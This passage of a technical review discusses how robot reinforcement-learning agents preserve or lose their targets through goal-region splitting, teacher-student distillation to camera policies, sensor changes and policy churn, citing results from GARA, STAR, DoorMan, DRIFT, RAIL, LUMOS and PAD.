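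The algorithm trains a neural network to predict the robot's state after k steps, and a verification tool then estimates all the states the robot could reach from anywhere in a region. Suppose the starting region is 0 to 4, the target region is 6 to 9, and the low level moves the robot right by five positions. The predicted region is then 5 to 9, three quarters of which lies inside the target. Suppose also that the algorithm counts the target as reachable if at least 90% of the predicted region lies inside it, and as unreachable if less than 10% does. Three quarters is between these thresholds, so the algorithm cuts the starting region in half and checks each half. The half from 2 to 4 leads entirely into the target. The half from 0 to 2 needs another cut, which shows that 1 to 2 leads into the target and 0 to 1 does not. The algorithm therefore divides the starting region into 0 to 1, 1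 to 2 and 2 to 4.

These predictions depend on the current low-level policy, which is still learning. GARA waits until the network's prediction errors have settled before splitting anything, because an earlier split could reflect the policy's temporary lack of skill rather than a permanent feature of the maze.

In *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen tested GARA over 20 runs in a U-shaped maze. Its success rate approached that of an agent with regions drawn by hand. HIRO, an earlier method that uses individual states as subgoals, did not learn the task in the same time. When the researchers swapped the start and the exit, GARA could reuse its regions without splitting them further, and it learned faster at first than an agent starting from scratch. The regions described how the robot could move through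 the maze, and this did not change when the reward moved.

GARA has trouble when its early regions are large and far away, because the low level can't learn to reach them. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) addresses this with STAR, which has three levels. A Commander chooses a region every 30 steps, a Tutor chooses an exact intermediate point every 10, and a Controller moves the robot. STAR was tested on a four-legged robot in a maze, a chasm task, and a maze whose barrier opened only after the robot faced a camera. Over ten runs per task, it learned faster and succeeded more often than GARA, HIRO, HRAC and LESSON. GARA couldn't solve even the plain maze. STAR still needs designers to choose the variables that define its regions, such as position for the plain maze and position plus orientation for the camera task.

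Zadem and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment and under some conditions on the final region, a finite number of splits is enough to make each region along the best route reachable from the one before. They also bound how much worse the resulting policy can be. The difference in reward at each step is at most kR + B, where R is the farthest the robot can move in one step and B is the greatest width of a region on the route. With k = 30, R = 0.5 and B = 4, the bound is 19. The reward is the negative distance to the exit and the maze is about 24 units wide, so a very poor route would still satisfy the bound.

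### Whether half a region is the same goal

Suppose STAR splits the region from 4 to 8 at position 6. The Tutor's reward is the negative distance to the centre of the chosen region, so its target moves from 6 to either 5 or 7. A robot that stops at 4.5 has reached the old region but not the new one from 6 to 8, so an instruction to reach that half is stricter than the original.

From every other region, STAR's Commander at first gives both halves the value it had given the whole, much as de Blanc's map would if it matched both to the same old state. If only the upper half leads to a doorway, the Commander learns from the environment's reward to send the robot there. The new subgoal is narrower but serves the same task.

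The split has a more immediate effect on a robot already inside the region. Suppose the Commander values the next region, B, at 5 and another region, C, at 4, so it sends the robot to B. After the split, the Commander resets B's value in each half. In the half from which the robot can reach B, it uses the highest value B has from any region. In the other half, it uses the lowest. If those values are 8 and 2, the Commander still chooses B in the first half but immediately switches to C in the second. The robot's exit is the same in both cases.

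A split can change the Commander's reward. Zadem and colleagues' formula defines this reward as the negative distance from the exit to the nearest point of the robot's current region. Suppose the exit is at position 10 and the robot stays at 5. If a split moves the upper end of the robot's region from 8 to 6, the reward changes from −2 to −4. The published pseudocode uses the robot's exact position instead, so a split would not change the reward. In both versions, the environment supplies the exit as an exact position, so splitting regions cannot move it.

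An agent whose final goal was the region itself would have no such protection. GARA and STAR split a region according to what the robot can reach from it, which may be unrelated to why someone wanted the robot there. If the purpose was to park anywhere between 4 and 8, both halves of a split region are equally good, and an agent that learned to accept only one would have narrowed its goal for no reason. Keeping the original region as an option would avoid this, but both methods replace it with its parts.

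*Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* proposes a learned goal space that contains both broad and specific goals, ordered by which goals include which others. In such a space, "anywhere between 4 and 8" could remain a goal even after the agent had learned to distinguish the two halves of that range. The proposal is for agents that train without external reward, so feedback from the environment would not correct a goal that had become too narrow.

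## Robots trained on simulator state and moved to cameras

The high-level policy in a hierarchical agent can recover when its subgoals change meaning, because it still receives reward from the environment. Many camera-guided robots learn to act from images by copying another policy, without receiving any reward, so they can't recover this way.

Engineers train these robots in a simulator, where falls are harmless and thousands of copies can practise at once, and then run the finished policy on a physical robot, a process called sim-to-real transfer. The simulator also supplies privileged information, which the deployed robot cannot measure directly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists contact forces, object positions and terrain shape as examples. Learning from this information takes less computation than learning from images, because the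 simulator doesn't have to render every scene and the policy doesn't have to learn to interpret images.

A common method trains two policies. A teacher learns by reinforcement learning from privileged information. A student, which receives only camera images and readings from the robot's own body, then learns to copy the teacher's actions. Engineers call this second step distillation.

### What the student learns from

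*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another. The teacher's inputs included the forces on its fingertips, the positions of the objects and tables, the current stage of the task, and the target for placing and lifting. The student received none of these. It was trained without a reward, to minimise the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's.

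The objective therefore affects such a student only through the teacher's actions. Suppose a teacher has learned to walk to the north exit of a hallway, and the designers then change the code to reward reaching the south end instead. A robot still training on the reward would learn to turn around, but a student copying the finished teacher would still learn to walk north.

The simplest way for the student to copy the teacher is behaviour cloning, in which the student learns from recordings of the teacher. A good teacher rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In DAgger, the student acts according to its current policy, and the teacher labels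 each state the student visits with the action the student should have taken (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The student then trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

VIRAL had half of the simulated robots follow the teacher and half follow the student. When every robot followed the teacher, the student's copying error fell quickly, but the student couldn't correct its own mistakes. The mixed version succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials on the real robot. A human expert operating the same robot by remote control succeeded every time, and a beginner 73% of the time.

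Even small copying errors can be costly over a long task. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, use a known bound on the difference between the teacher's expected return and the student's:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2√2 r_max √ε / (1 − γ)².

Here r_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and ε is an upper limit on the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the states the teacher visits. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, the student's return could be up to about 2.8 lower than the teacher's. With ε = 0.01 the bound is about 28, which is useless because the returns can't differ by more than 20. A student can't make ε small if the teacher acts on something the camera doesn't show.

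### A goal the student cannot see

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a corridor of cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end it is at and walks straight there. The student sees only the cells near it, though it remembers what it has seen and done.

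In the middle of the corridor, the teacher's label is "left" in half of the episodes and "right" in the other half, while the student's observations are the same. If the student goes right with probability p, its average loss is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = ½, where it is about 0.69. A student that goes right 99% of the time has a loss of about 2.31, so training strongly penalizes committing to a direction. The student wanders at random until it can see one of the ends, then walks straight to the goal.

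An agent with the same limited view would do much better to commit to one direction, walk to the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. If the agent can see one cell in each direction, the average number of steps to the goal is as follows.

| | Goal 4 cells away | Goal 20 cells away |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4 | 20 |
| Best policy with the student's view | 7 | 39 |
| Student that copies the teacher perfectly | 13 | 381 |

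Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any observation o, the student's best imitation is

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o],

the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look like o. They call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. If the goal were on the right in 70% of episodes, the student would go right with probability 0.7. A student trained on squared error, like VIRAL's, averages the actions themselves. If "left" were a speed of −1 and "right" a speed of 1, it would stand still in the middle of the corridor.

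The wandering student goes directly to the correct end as soon as it has the information to do so, though its first few steps alone might suggest that it has no goal. It has no tendency to search because the teacher never needed to search and so never demonstrated it.

Copying can also produce behaviour that looks like a preference for risk. In another of Weihs and colleagues' tasks, an agent chooses among four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but requires a ten-digit code, which the agent must learn by trial and error. The other three open freely. In each episode, one of these three, chosen at random, gives 2 and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it, so it takes no risk. A student that copies the teacher without knowing this picks one of the three free doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3.

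Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested whether the missing information causes such failures. An agent started at the centre of a grid and had to reach the correct one of four corners, which only the teacher could identify. Students trained with DAgger reached it in 38% of episodes, while agents trained directly on the reward with the same limited view always reached it. When students received the teacher's observations, the copying methods matched or came close to the teacher in this task and three others. This is good evidence that the students failed because they lacked information, and that copying works well when they have it.

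### DoorMan: copying, then practice with a reward

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, added a reward after the copying step. Their system, DoorMan, controls a humanoid robot that opens doors using an ordinary colour camera. Its training has three phases:

1. A teacher learns from privileged information, including the position of the door and the forces on the robot's hands. Its reward guides it through six stages, from walking to the door to passing through it.
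2. A student learns from the teacher with DAgger, using images and the robot's body sensors.
3. The student practises without the teacher and receives a reward mainly for succeeding.

The third phase uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with others in the same group. An attempt's score is its return minus the group's mean return, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, every score is zero and the student learns nothing about how to succeed, so the student must already succeed sometimes for the method to work.

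In simulation, the teachers opened 80–90% of doors. The students levelled off at 50–70% after copying the teachers and reached 81–86% after further training with the reward. They also developed behaviours that the teachers had never shown, such as keeping the handle in the centre of the camera's view. The teachers did not need to see the handle because they received its position as numbers. Keeping the handle in view serves the students' original goal of opening the door, though an observer might mistake it for a new goal.

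The reward also changed between phases. The teacher's reward penalized touching the door frame and awkward arm positions, among other things. The student's reward was mostly for success, with small penalties for fast or jerky movement. A student could therefore match its teacher's success rate while touching the frame more often.

On real doors, DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators and 60% for non-experts controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset. DoorMan was also 23–32% faster than the operators, who often misjudged the force of the springs in the handle and hinge.

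Training with a reward can't always repair a policy learned by copying a teacher. In the four-door task, the student would have to stop choosing the doors without a code and then guess the right one of 59,049 ten-digit codes, where each digit has three possible values. Weihs and colleagues instead combine copying and reward from the start, and give copying less weight wherever a student with the same view couldn't reproduce the teacher's action. Their method earned the full reward of 1 for the coded door, while the best method that only copied averaged −0.59.

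*Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) uses a simpler mixture. Its student minimises λ times a reward-based loss plus (1 − λ) times the DAgger loss. The weight λ rises during training and stays at 0.9 for the last 20,000 of 28,000 iterations, so by then the student learns mainly from the rewards for its own actions.

### DRIFT: training the camera policy directly

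Marangola, Bronars and colleagues at MIT (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, compared distillation with DRIFT, their method that has no teacher. They used DRIFT to train a robot arm's camera policy directly on the task reward. The critic received privileged information during training, but the actor, the only part the finished robot needs, worked from images and joint readings throughout.

Learning from images is usually slow because the vision network has to train along with the policy. DRIFT uses an encoder pretrained on a large collection of natural images and freezes its weights, mainly for speed, but also to keep its features from specialising to simulated images. Because the weights are frozen, the same image produces the same encoder features throughout training, which prevents the kind of drift that moved subgoals in hierarchical agents. The layers after the encoder still learn, so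 the actor's internal representation can change.

The researchers gave both DRIFT and distillation the same frozen encoder and actor architecture, and 150 hours of GPU time, including training the teacher. In familiar simulated conditions, DRIFT's success rate was about 9% higher than distillation's in relative terms. The researchers then made objects heavier or larger, changed the starting positions and goals, moved the camera and pushed the robot. In these out-of-distribution tests, the distilled students' success rate fell by about 42% relative to familiar conditions, while DRIFT's fell by 14%, which increased DRIFT's relative advantage to 61%.

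The difference was also large on the real arm. One task was to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, and the other, Push-T, was to push a T-shaped block into a marked position.

| Task | Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | DRIFT | 82.3% | 66.7% |
| Peg insertion | Distillation, frozen encoder | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| Peg insertion | Distillation, trainable encoder | 74.6% | 6.7% |
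| Push-T | DRIFT | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Push-T | Distillation, frozen encoder | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Push-T | Distillation, trainable encoder | 92.1% | 16.7% |

Each real-world figure comes from 30 trials of the best of three training runs. Both methods always succeeded at a simpler task, picking up a cube. When the researchers replaced the cube with four unfamiliar objects, DRIFT succeeded in 88.8% of trials and the distilled policy in 50%.

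One possible reason for DRIFT's advantage is that the copying loss doesn't depend on an error's consequences. A 1 mm error adds the same loss whether the peg is in open air or at the edge of the hole, while a reward penalises the error only when it affects the outcome. Marangola and colleagues conclude that direct training produces more robust behaviour, but they did not isolate the mechanism.

But whether the reward's effects carried over to real images depended heavily on the encoder. The researchers also trained DRIFT policies for peg insertion with other frozen encoders. Two of these policies, trained with the same reward as the successful one, succeeded about 73% of the time in simulation but only 3.3% and 10% of the time on the real robot.

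Distillation does not always do worse than direct training. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on simulated walking and running robots and found distillation competitive when the robots' movements were predictable. It did less well relative to direct training as the researchers added random noise to the motors, which makes the robot's true state harder to infer from the camera images so far. Students also did better when their teachers had trained with some extra noise.

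Song and colleagues relate the cost of copying to the student's uncertainty about the true state. Suppose total returns lie between 0 and 1, and the student averages the teacher's actions correctly over the states that fit its history. Its expected loss is then at most

2 Σ (1 − probability of the most likely state),

summed over the steps of the task and averaged over episodes. If the student is 99% sure of the state at each of 20 steps, it can lose at most 0.4. In the middle of Weihs and colleagues' corridor, it is only 50% sure, so a single step adds 1 to the bound and makes it useless.

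### Teachers that a student can copy

Another approach is to change the teacher's reward. Messikommer and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever the student would act differently from the teacher. In one of their mazes, a safe path runs through lava, but the student can't distinguish the path from the lava. A teacher trained without the penalty takes the path, and its students fail to follow. A teacher trained with it walks around the maze, and its student reached the target in every test. In a drone simulation, the method also taught the teacher to face the direction of flight, so that obstacles appeared in the student's camera. The student's success rate was 46%, compared with 8% for a student trained with DAgger.

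This teacher no longer maximises the original reward, so its return can be much lower. When Mammadov and colleagues tried the method on a simulated task called QuarterCheetah, the teacher's return averaged 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher.

RAIL, Mammadov and colleagues' own method, keeps the reward and restricts the teacher's inputs. Two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, learn to give matching codes to the same moment and different codes to different moments. The policy is trained on the teacher's codes, and the finished robot runs the same policy on the student's codes. Whatever target the policy has learned should therefore carry over as long as the codes match.

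In the four-corner task, the student reached the target every time. A separate network predicted the target corner from the teacher's codes with 25.4% accuracy, about chance level. The teacher therefore had to search the corners, and the student could search in the same way. When the researchers also used the reward to train the encoders, the student's success rate fell to 28% because the codes began to include information that only the teacher had.

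RAIL's encoders keep changing during training, so the method also penalises encoder updates that change the policy's outputs, whereas HESS's anchor penalised changes in the codes. Without RAIL's penalty, the student's success rate in an obstacle course fell from 100% to 53%, and the teacher's fell almost as far. The penalty discourages sudden changes in behaviour when the encoder updates, but it doesn't depend on which target the behaviour serves.

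### Whether a failing robot has lost the goal

A robot's failures alone don't show that it has a different goal. DoorMan's non-expert operators failed to get through two doors in five, even though that was what they were trying to do. The student is also a new network that started without the teacher's goal, so the first question is whether copying the teacher gave it that goal.

In the drone experiment, all the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, while students trained by behaviour cloning or DAgger succeeded less than 10% of the time. According to Messikommer and colleagues, the few successes came when the drone happened to start with its camera facing the obstacles. This suggests that the students usually crashed because they lacked information, since they could avoid obstacles they saw.

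Marangola and colleagues found that the distilled policy's internal features on the real robot were less typical of its simulated runs than DRIFT's were of its own. This evidence is less clear, because unfamiliar features could either make a robot clumsy or send it confidently to the wrong place.

The researchers also moved the hole and the Push-T target beyond their training ranges, and the distilled students' success rates fell much faster than DRIFT's. A student that reaches the new hole but jams the peg lacks the skill to insert it, while one that carries the peg to the middle of the old range may have learned to aim for a location or misread the image. The experiment counted all of these as failures. None of these studies tested which target its failing robots were pursuing, so their success rates show a loss of capability at the designers' task but can't rule out a change of target.

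A success can be just as ambiguous. Messikommer and colleagues also trained a robot arm to open a drawer, and some students succeeded without relying much on their cameras because the cabinet's position varied so little that they could memorise the movement. Such a student might have learned only to pull at one point in space. Moving the cabinet further would show whether the student followed the drawer.

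## New sensors under an unchanged reward

The student robots had to learn new policies because their teachers' policies could not use camera images. Engineers face the same problem whenever they replace a robot's camera or add a sensor while its body, surroundings and task stay the same. Methods for transferring a policy to the new sensors differ in where they keep the target, and therefore in what the agent still needs after the transfer.

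### Steering by the reward alone

In *Reward as Observation*, a team at Georgia Tech removed sensor readings from the policy's input. The policy receives only its past rewards and actions, which an LSTM tracks. If the new environment gives the same rewards for the same movements, the policy's input stays the same whether the robot has a camera, a laser scanner or no sensors.

Suppose a robot on an open floor receives a reward equal to minus its distance from a goal 3 metres east and 4 metres north. It can locate the goal in two exploratory steps. Its first reward is −5. When it moves one metre east, the reward rises to −4.47. The squared distance has fallen from 25 to 20, so the goal must have been 3 metres to the east, though it could still be north or south. The robot then moves one metre north, and the reward rises to −3.61, so the goal must be north.

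The team trained the policy with PPO and penalized it for departing from the actions of an expert that received the full state. The policy reached 95% of a state-based policy's performance at moving a point to a target, 66% at balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% at driving a car around a track. In the driving task, the policy sometimes steered away from the middle of the track to test how the reward would change.

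When the researchers swapped the colours in the three environments, the average scores fell from 97.1 to 96.0, from 758.7 to 755.5 and from 775.4 to 715.9. The policy never receives the colours, so these differences must be due to chance. The driving scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 200 over 50 trials. The same driving policy also worked on a 3D version of the track without retraining, and it steered a simulated Stretch robot through scans of two real buildings.

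A single number gives less information about the robot's situation as that situation becomes more complex. With a history of fixed length, the policy earned 98.7% of the maximum reward when the point moved along a line, 88% in four dimensions and 57% in six. A state-based policy stayed above 99% throughout. The researchers bound the loss by Lε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in estimating the state from past rewards and actions, and L is the most the optimal value can change per unit of distance. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1. They expect ε to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

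The reward also has to be dense, meaning informative almost everywhere. In the hallway, where every step before the exit gives 0, the policy would have no guidance until it reached the exit. The driving game's own reward was too sparse, so the team replaced it with e⁻ᵈ × cos θ, where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. The policy therefore keeps this substitute as its objective in a new environment, not the game's original scoring.

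### A target that follows the reward channel

If the designers moved the goal on the open floor to the south-west, a policy of this kind could find it there without further training. No change of sensors can alter the target as long as the reward channel works. A faulty or manipulated channel would redirect the robot at once, which is close to de Blanc's objection to agents like AIXI.

Many robots receive no reward once they are in use, so the team tried to estimate it from images. They collected 100,000 samples of the pole-balancing task and trained one network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the full state. The reward-based policy scored 736 with estimated rewards, compared with 836 with true rewards. A state-based policy given estimated states scored 189, no better than random actions. But a policy that relies on estimated rewards pursues whatever the estimator rates highly.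 If the estimator overrated images that contained some irrelevant object, the policy would steer toward that object.

The reward-based policy can also act as a DAgger teacher. A student that received images of the 3D track drove almost optimally after 70,000 steps. It needs no reward after training but, unlike the teacher, cannot follow a moving goal. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

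### A frozen model of the old task

An earlier approach keeps a learned model of the task and continues to train on the reward. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer RL Across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, first train an agent with the old sensors. Besides its encoder and policy, the agent learns a transition model, which predicts the next code from the current code and action, and a reward model, which predicts the reward. After the sensors change, the researchers freeze both models and train a new encoder and a new policy to minimise

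L_base + λ(L_P + L_R).

L_base is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_P and L_R are the squared errors of the frozen transition and reward models when given the new codes, and λ weights those errors.

In the earlier corridor example, the exit is at position 6 and the old code for position x is x. The transition model has learned that a step right adds 1 to the code, and the reward model has learned that entering code 6 earns the reward. If a new encoder reversed the codes to 6 − x, the transition model's predictions would be off by 2 at every step. If it shifted them to x + 3, the transition model would still be correct, but the reward model would predict the reward at position 3. HESS's triplet loss would not penalise either error, but the frozen models penalise both.

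The method assumes that some function f converts each new observation into an old one with the same dynamics and rewards. For a camera with a higher resolution, f could reduce the resolution. Sun and colleagues prove that if transitions are deterministic and the old models are exact, f followed by the old encoder is a suitable new encoder. But the assumption excludes some of the most useful sensors. For example, if a robot knew only its row in the hallway, a moisture sensor would let it distinguish the puddle from the dry cells on either side, but no single old state could have the dynamics of both the puddle and the dry cells.

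Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. Three replaced numerical inputs with images, and three added sensor readings, increasing the input from 17 numbers to 145 in two cases. The last removed a ball's velocity and supplied nine past frames instead. Over ten runs per task, the method learned faster than training from scratch and faster than combining the old policy head with a new encoder. It helped less with a simulated walker whose movements were harder to predict. Because the new policy starts afresh, a high final score shows only that the agent relearned the designers' target.

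*Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) presents LUMOS, a method that keeps the old policy and needs no reward after the sensors change. LUMOS learns a map from new observations back to old ones, and the old policy acts on the translated observations. To learn the map, LUMOS runs the same action sequences with the old and new sensors, then adjusts the map until the translated observations match the old ones at each step in their average, their spread and sometimes further statistics. If the map is exactly right, the old policy acts in each state as it did before the change and earns the same return.

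LUMOS was tested with rotated coordinates, ten times as many sensor readings, and images in place of numbers. It often came close to the best performance with a tenth of the samples that training from scratch required. It also outperformed Sun and colleagues' method, even though that method received rewards. However, LUMOS needs continued access to the old environment, while Sun and colleagues assume it is gone.

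### Adapting the encoder without a reward

A deployed robot may have neither a reward nor access to its training environment. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) presents PAD, a method that lets such a robot keep learning from its own images. PAD attaches two heads to one encoder. One outputs the robot's next action. The other uses the encodings from before and after a step to predict which action the robot took. Before deployment, the network trains on both the reward and the accuracy of these predictions.

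After deployment, the robot trains only on the guessing loss. It can check every guess against what it actually did, so it needs no outside help. After each step, it adjusts the encoder and the guessing head but keeps the action head fixed.

The table shows average returns for a simulated walker in scenes with randomly changed colours. Domain randomisation means training in advance on scenes with many different colours.

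| Task | Domain randomisation | PAD's network, no adaptation | PAD's network, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 594 | 406 | 468 |
| Stand | 715 | 743 | 797 |
| Walk, episodes ten times as long | – | 3,830 | 5,505 |
| Stand, episodes ten times as long | – | 7,832 | 8,566 |

Adaptation raised the walking return by 15% in ordinary episodes and by 44% in long ones, where the encoder had more time to adjust. Domain randomisation still did better in ordinary walking episodes.

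PAD's update doesn't use the goal. Suppose two robots have the same encoder and guessing head, but one has an action head that steers it north and the other has one that steers it south. Given the same images and actions, their encoders would change in the same way. The goal influences the update only indirectly, by affecting where the robot goes and which images it collects.

Suppose the guessing head in the corridor example infers each step from the difference between two codes. If a new camera causes the encoder to add 3 to every code, the differences stay the same, so every guess is correct and PAD makes no correction. The action head still stops at code 6, which now represents position 3.

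Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly prevent the encoder from drifting away from the task. In the walker and similar tasks, they found that adaptation did little harm even when it did not help. They suggest this is because the encoder had already been trained on both losses together.

The results were very different in a 3D maze, where the agent gained reward for reaching green columns and lost it for reaching lanterns and for taking time. With a new floor texture, adapting by predicting actions lowered the average return from −47 to −530. When the second head instead predicted how far an image had been rotated, adaptation raised the return from −294 to −209. A random agent scored −868. These returns don't show whether the agent that scored −530 had started seeking lanterns or had become worse at finding its way. Counting the columns and lanterns it reached would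 help distinguish the two.

Two methods add safeguards. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) updates the actor using a frozen critic's value estimates, so the original reward still influences the update. The critic may be wrong about unfamiliar observations, and the method tries to limit the critic's overconfidence. *VANE* (Ji, Xia et al., 2026) keeps each proposed update separate from the live policy and adopts it only if later observations support it. This should filter out updates that predict the robot's surroundings badly, but an update could predict them well and still change the objective.

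### When matching features preserves the goal

If every state gets the same code as before, a fixed action head makes the same choices, just as OpenAI Five did immediately after exact surgery. Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, try to achieve this without a reward. They store codes from the training environment. In the new environment, a discriminator network learns to distinguish new codes from stored ones, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. A second loss penalizes new codes that don't follow the old dynamics.

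With distracting backgrounds, agents' average return was 213 without adaptation, 279 with PAD and 425 with this method, compared with 835 in the original scenes. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that PAD performed poorly because its loss doesn't push the new codes toward the old distribution. In a separate test without the discriminator, the dynamics loss alone lowered the average return from 228 to 176.

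More direct evidence about the goal comes from a real robot arm that had learned in simulation to reach for a red disc. Before adaptation, the arm kept moving to the edge of the table wherever the disc was, and it succeeded in 15% of 20 trials. After the researchers adapted only the encoder, without any reward, the arm reached the disc about 90% of the time. The frozen action head must still have been able to head for the disc, so the earlier failures came from the codes it received, although an observer could reasonably have taken them for a lost goal.

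Matching the overall distribution of codes doesn't guarantee that each state keeps its old code. Suppose a lamp is green when the reward is at the north exit and red when it is at the south exit, and each happens half the time. The encoder for a new camera then swaps the codes for the two colours. Both codes are still equally common, and the robot's actions don't affect the lamp, so neither the discriminator nor the dynamics loss can detect the swap. The robot still navigates well, but it goes to the wrong exit. If the lamp were green 70% of the time, the swap would change how often each code appears, and the discriminator could detect it.

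The table shows which training signals would reveal each error.

| Error in the new codes | PAD's guesses | LUMOS's statistics | Sun and colleagues' two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions shifted by 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positions reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equally common lamp colours swapped | No | No | Yes |

Only Sun and colleagues' method detects the swapped lamp, because it alone compares predicted rewards with real ones.

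Designers who anticipate a change of sensors can prepare the encoder for it. In *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) use a simulator to produce observations of the same state under different settings, and train the encoder to give them all the same code. They also make the distances between codes reflect differences in reward and in what happens next. Their guarantees require each observation to reveal the full state.

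### When the feedback can change too

The methods so far assume that the reward stays the same. *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement* (Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel, 2020) defines a broader problem, Protean Learning, in which an agent's inputs, outputs and feedback may all change. Its example is a rover that follows a person. The rover's rear camera might break, one of its tracks might jam, and engineers might add an engine or an infrared sensor. Its feedback might measure how close it is to the person or how much charge its battery has.

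The objective is to find a learning procedure that makes all the feedback values Pareto-maximal, meaning none can rise without another falling. Suppose the rover scores 9 for closeness and 3 for battery charge when it follows the person, and 2 and 10 when it parks at a charger. While closeness is the only feedback, the rover should follow the person. Once the engineers add the battery signal, neither option is better on both measures, so a rover that stops following and parks still meets the objective. If the closeness signal then fails, parking is the better option. Under this definition, the agent can keep learning through all these changes, but it doesn't have to keep its original target.

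Bonnici and colleagues tested only changes in input and left changes in feedback to future work. They trained a recurrent network to reproduce known correct outputs, which defined the task throughout, and then added or removed one of its two input channels. Weights for a new channel started at zero. Over 1,000 runs for each combination of settings, continuing with the edited network produced lower errors on average than starting again. Errors sometimes rose briefly, for example when the network lost an input or gained a redundant one.

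## Features that keep moving under a fixed reward

The rover's engineers choose when to add a sensor, just as OpenAI chose when to perform surgery. But an encoder that keeps training also changes the representation, even while the sensors, task and reward function stay the same. Researchers in continual learning, which studies agents that never stop training, have measured the effect of this change on agents' scores, but rarely on their goals.

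### Why an update on one state changes another

An agent with a table stores a separate Q-value for each state and action, so it can correct one without touching the rest. A neural network computes all its Q-values from the same weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the approximate size of the side effect. When the agent updates its estimate for action a₁ in state s₁, its estimate for action a₂ in another state s₂ changes by about

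α δ g(s₁, a₁) · g(s₂, a₂).

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the TD error in s₁, and g is the gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects a Q-value. The dot product is large when both estimates depend on the same weights in the same way.

Suppose the value of going east has the gradient (1, 0) in s₁ and (0.8, 0.6) in s₂, with α = 0.1 and δ = 1. An update in s₁ raises the value of east by 0.1 in s₁ and by 0.08 in s₂. If the agent valued north at 0.90 and east at 0.85 in s₂, east is now worth 0.93, so the agent switches from north to east in a state it did not train on.

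### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They used 15 Atari video games to train DoubleDQN, a common form of deep Q-learning, and R2D2, an agent whose network has a memory. Both agents keep an older copy of their network to compute stable learning targets. Whenever this copy was exactly one update old, the researchers gave the copy and the current network the same states from the replay buffer and counted how often their highest-valued actions differed.

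A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. At a rate of 10%, an agent changes its preferred action in an average state a million times over 10 million updates. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of all preferred actions, and the median guess was 1,000.

Churn continued with fixed training data, and with actual returns in place of the network's shifting targets. It fell sharply only when learning was restricted to a linear function. This suggests that features changing during training are an important cause, although noisy updates also contribute.

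In the game Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with each update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many of these changes are harmless, because going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. But policies with equal value can also lead to different exits, and if a robot switched from one exit to another, the reward would not push it back to its earlier choice. Schaul and colleagues counted changed actions but did not check whether the agents' destinations changed.

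Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO and two actor-critic methods. PPO limits how far each update can move the action probabilities, but only for states in the current training batch. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing outputs on a separate batch. With networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised a simulated ant's average return after 10 million steps from 3,014 to 4,917. The penalty compares each network with the one just before it, so small changes can still add up, as they could with HESS's anchor.

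Some churn can help agents learn. Schaul and colleagues found that churn helps DoubleDQN explore, often well enough to replace its random actions. They also found that an agent can get most of this benefit from much less churn than normal training produces.

### The primacy bias and resets

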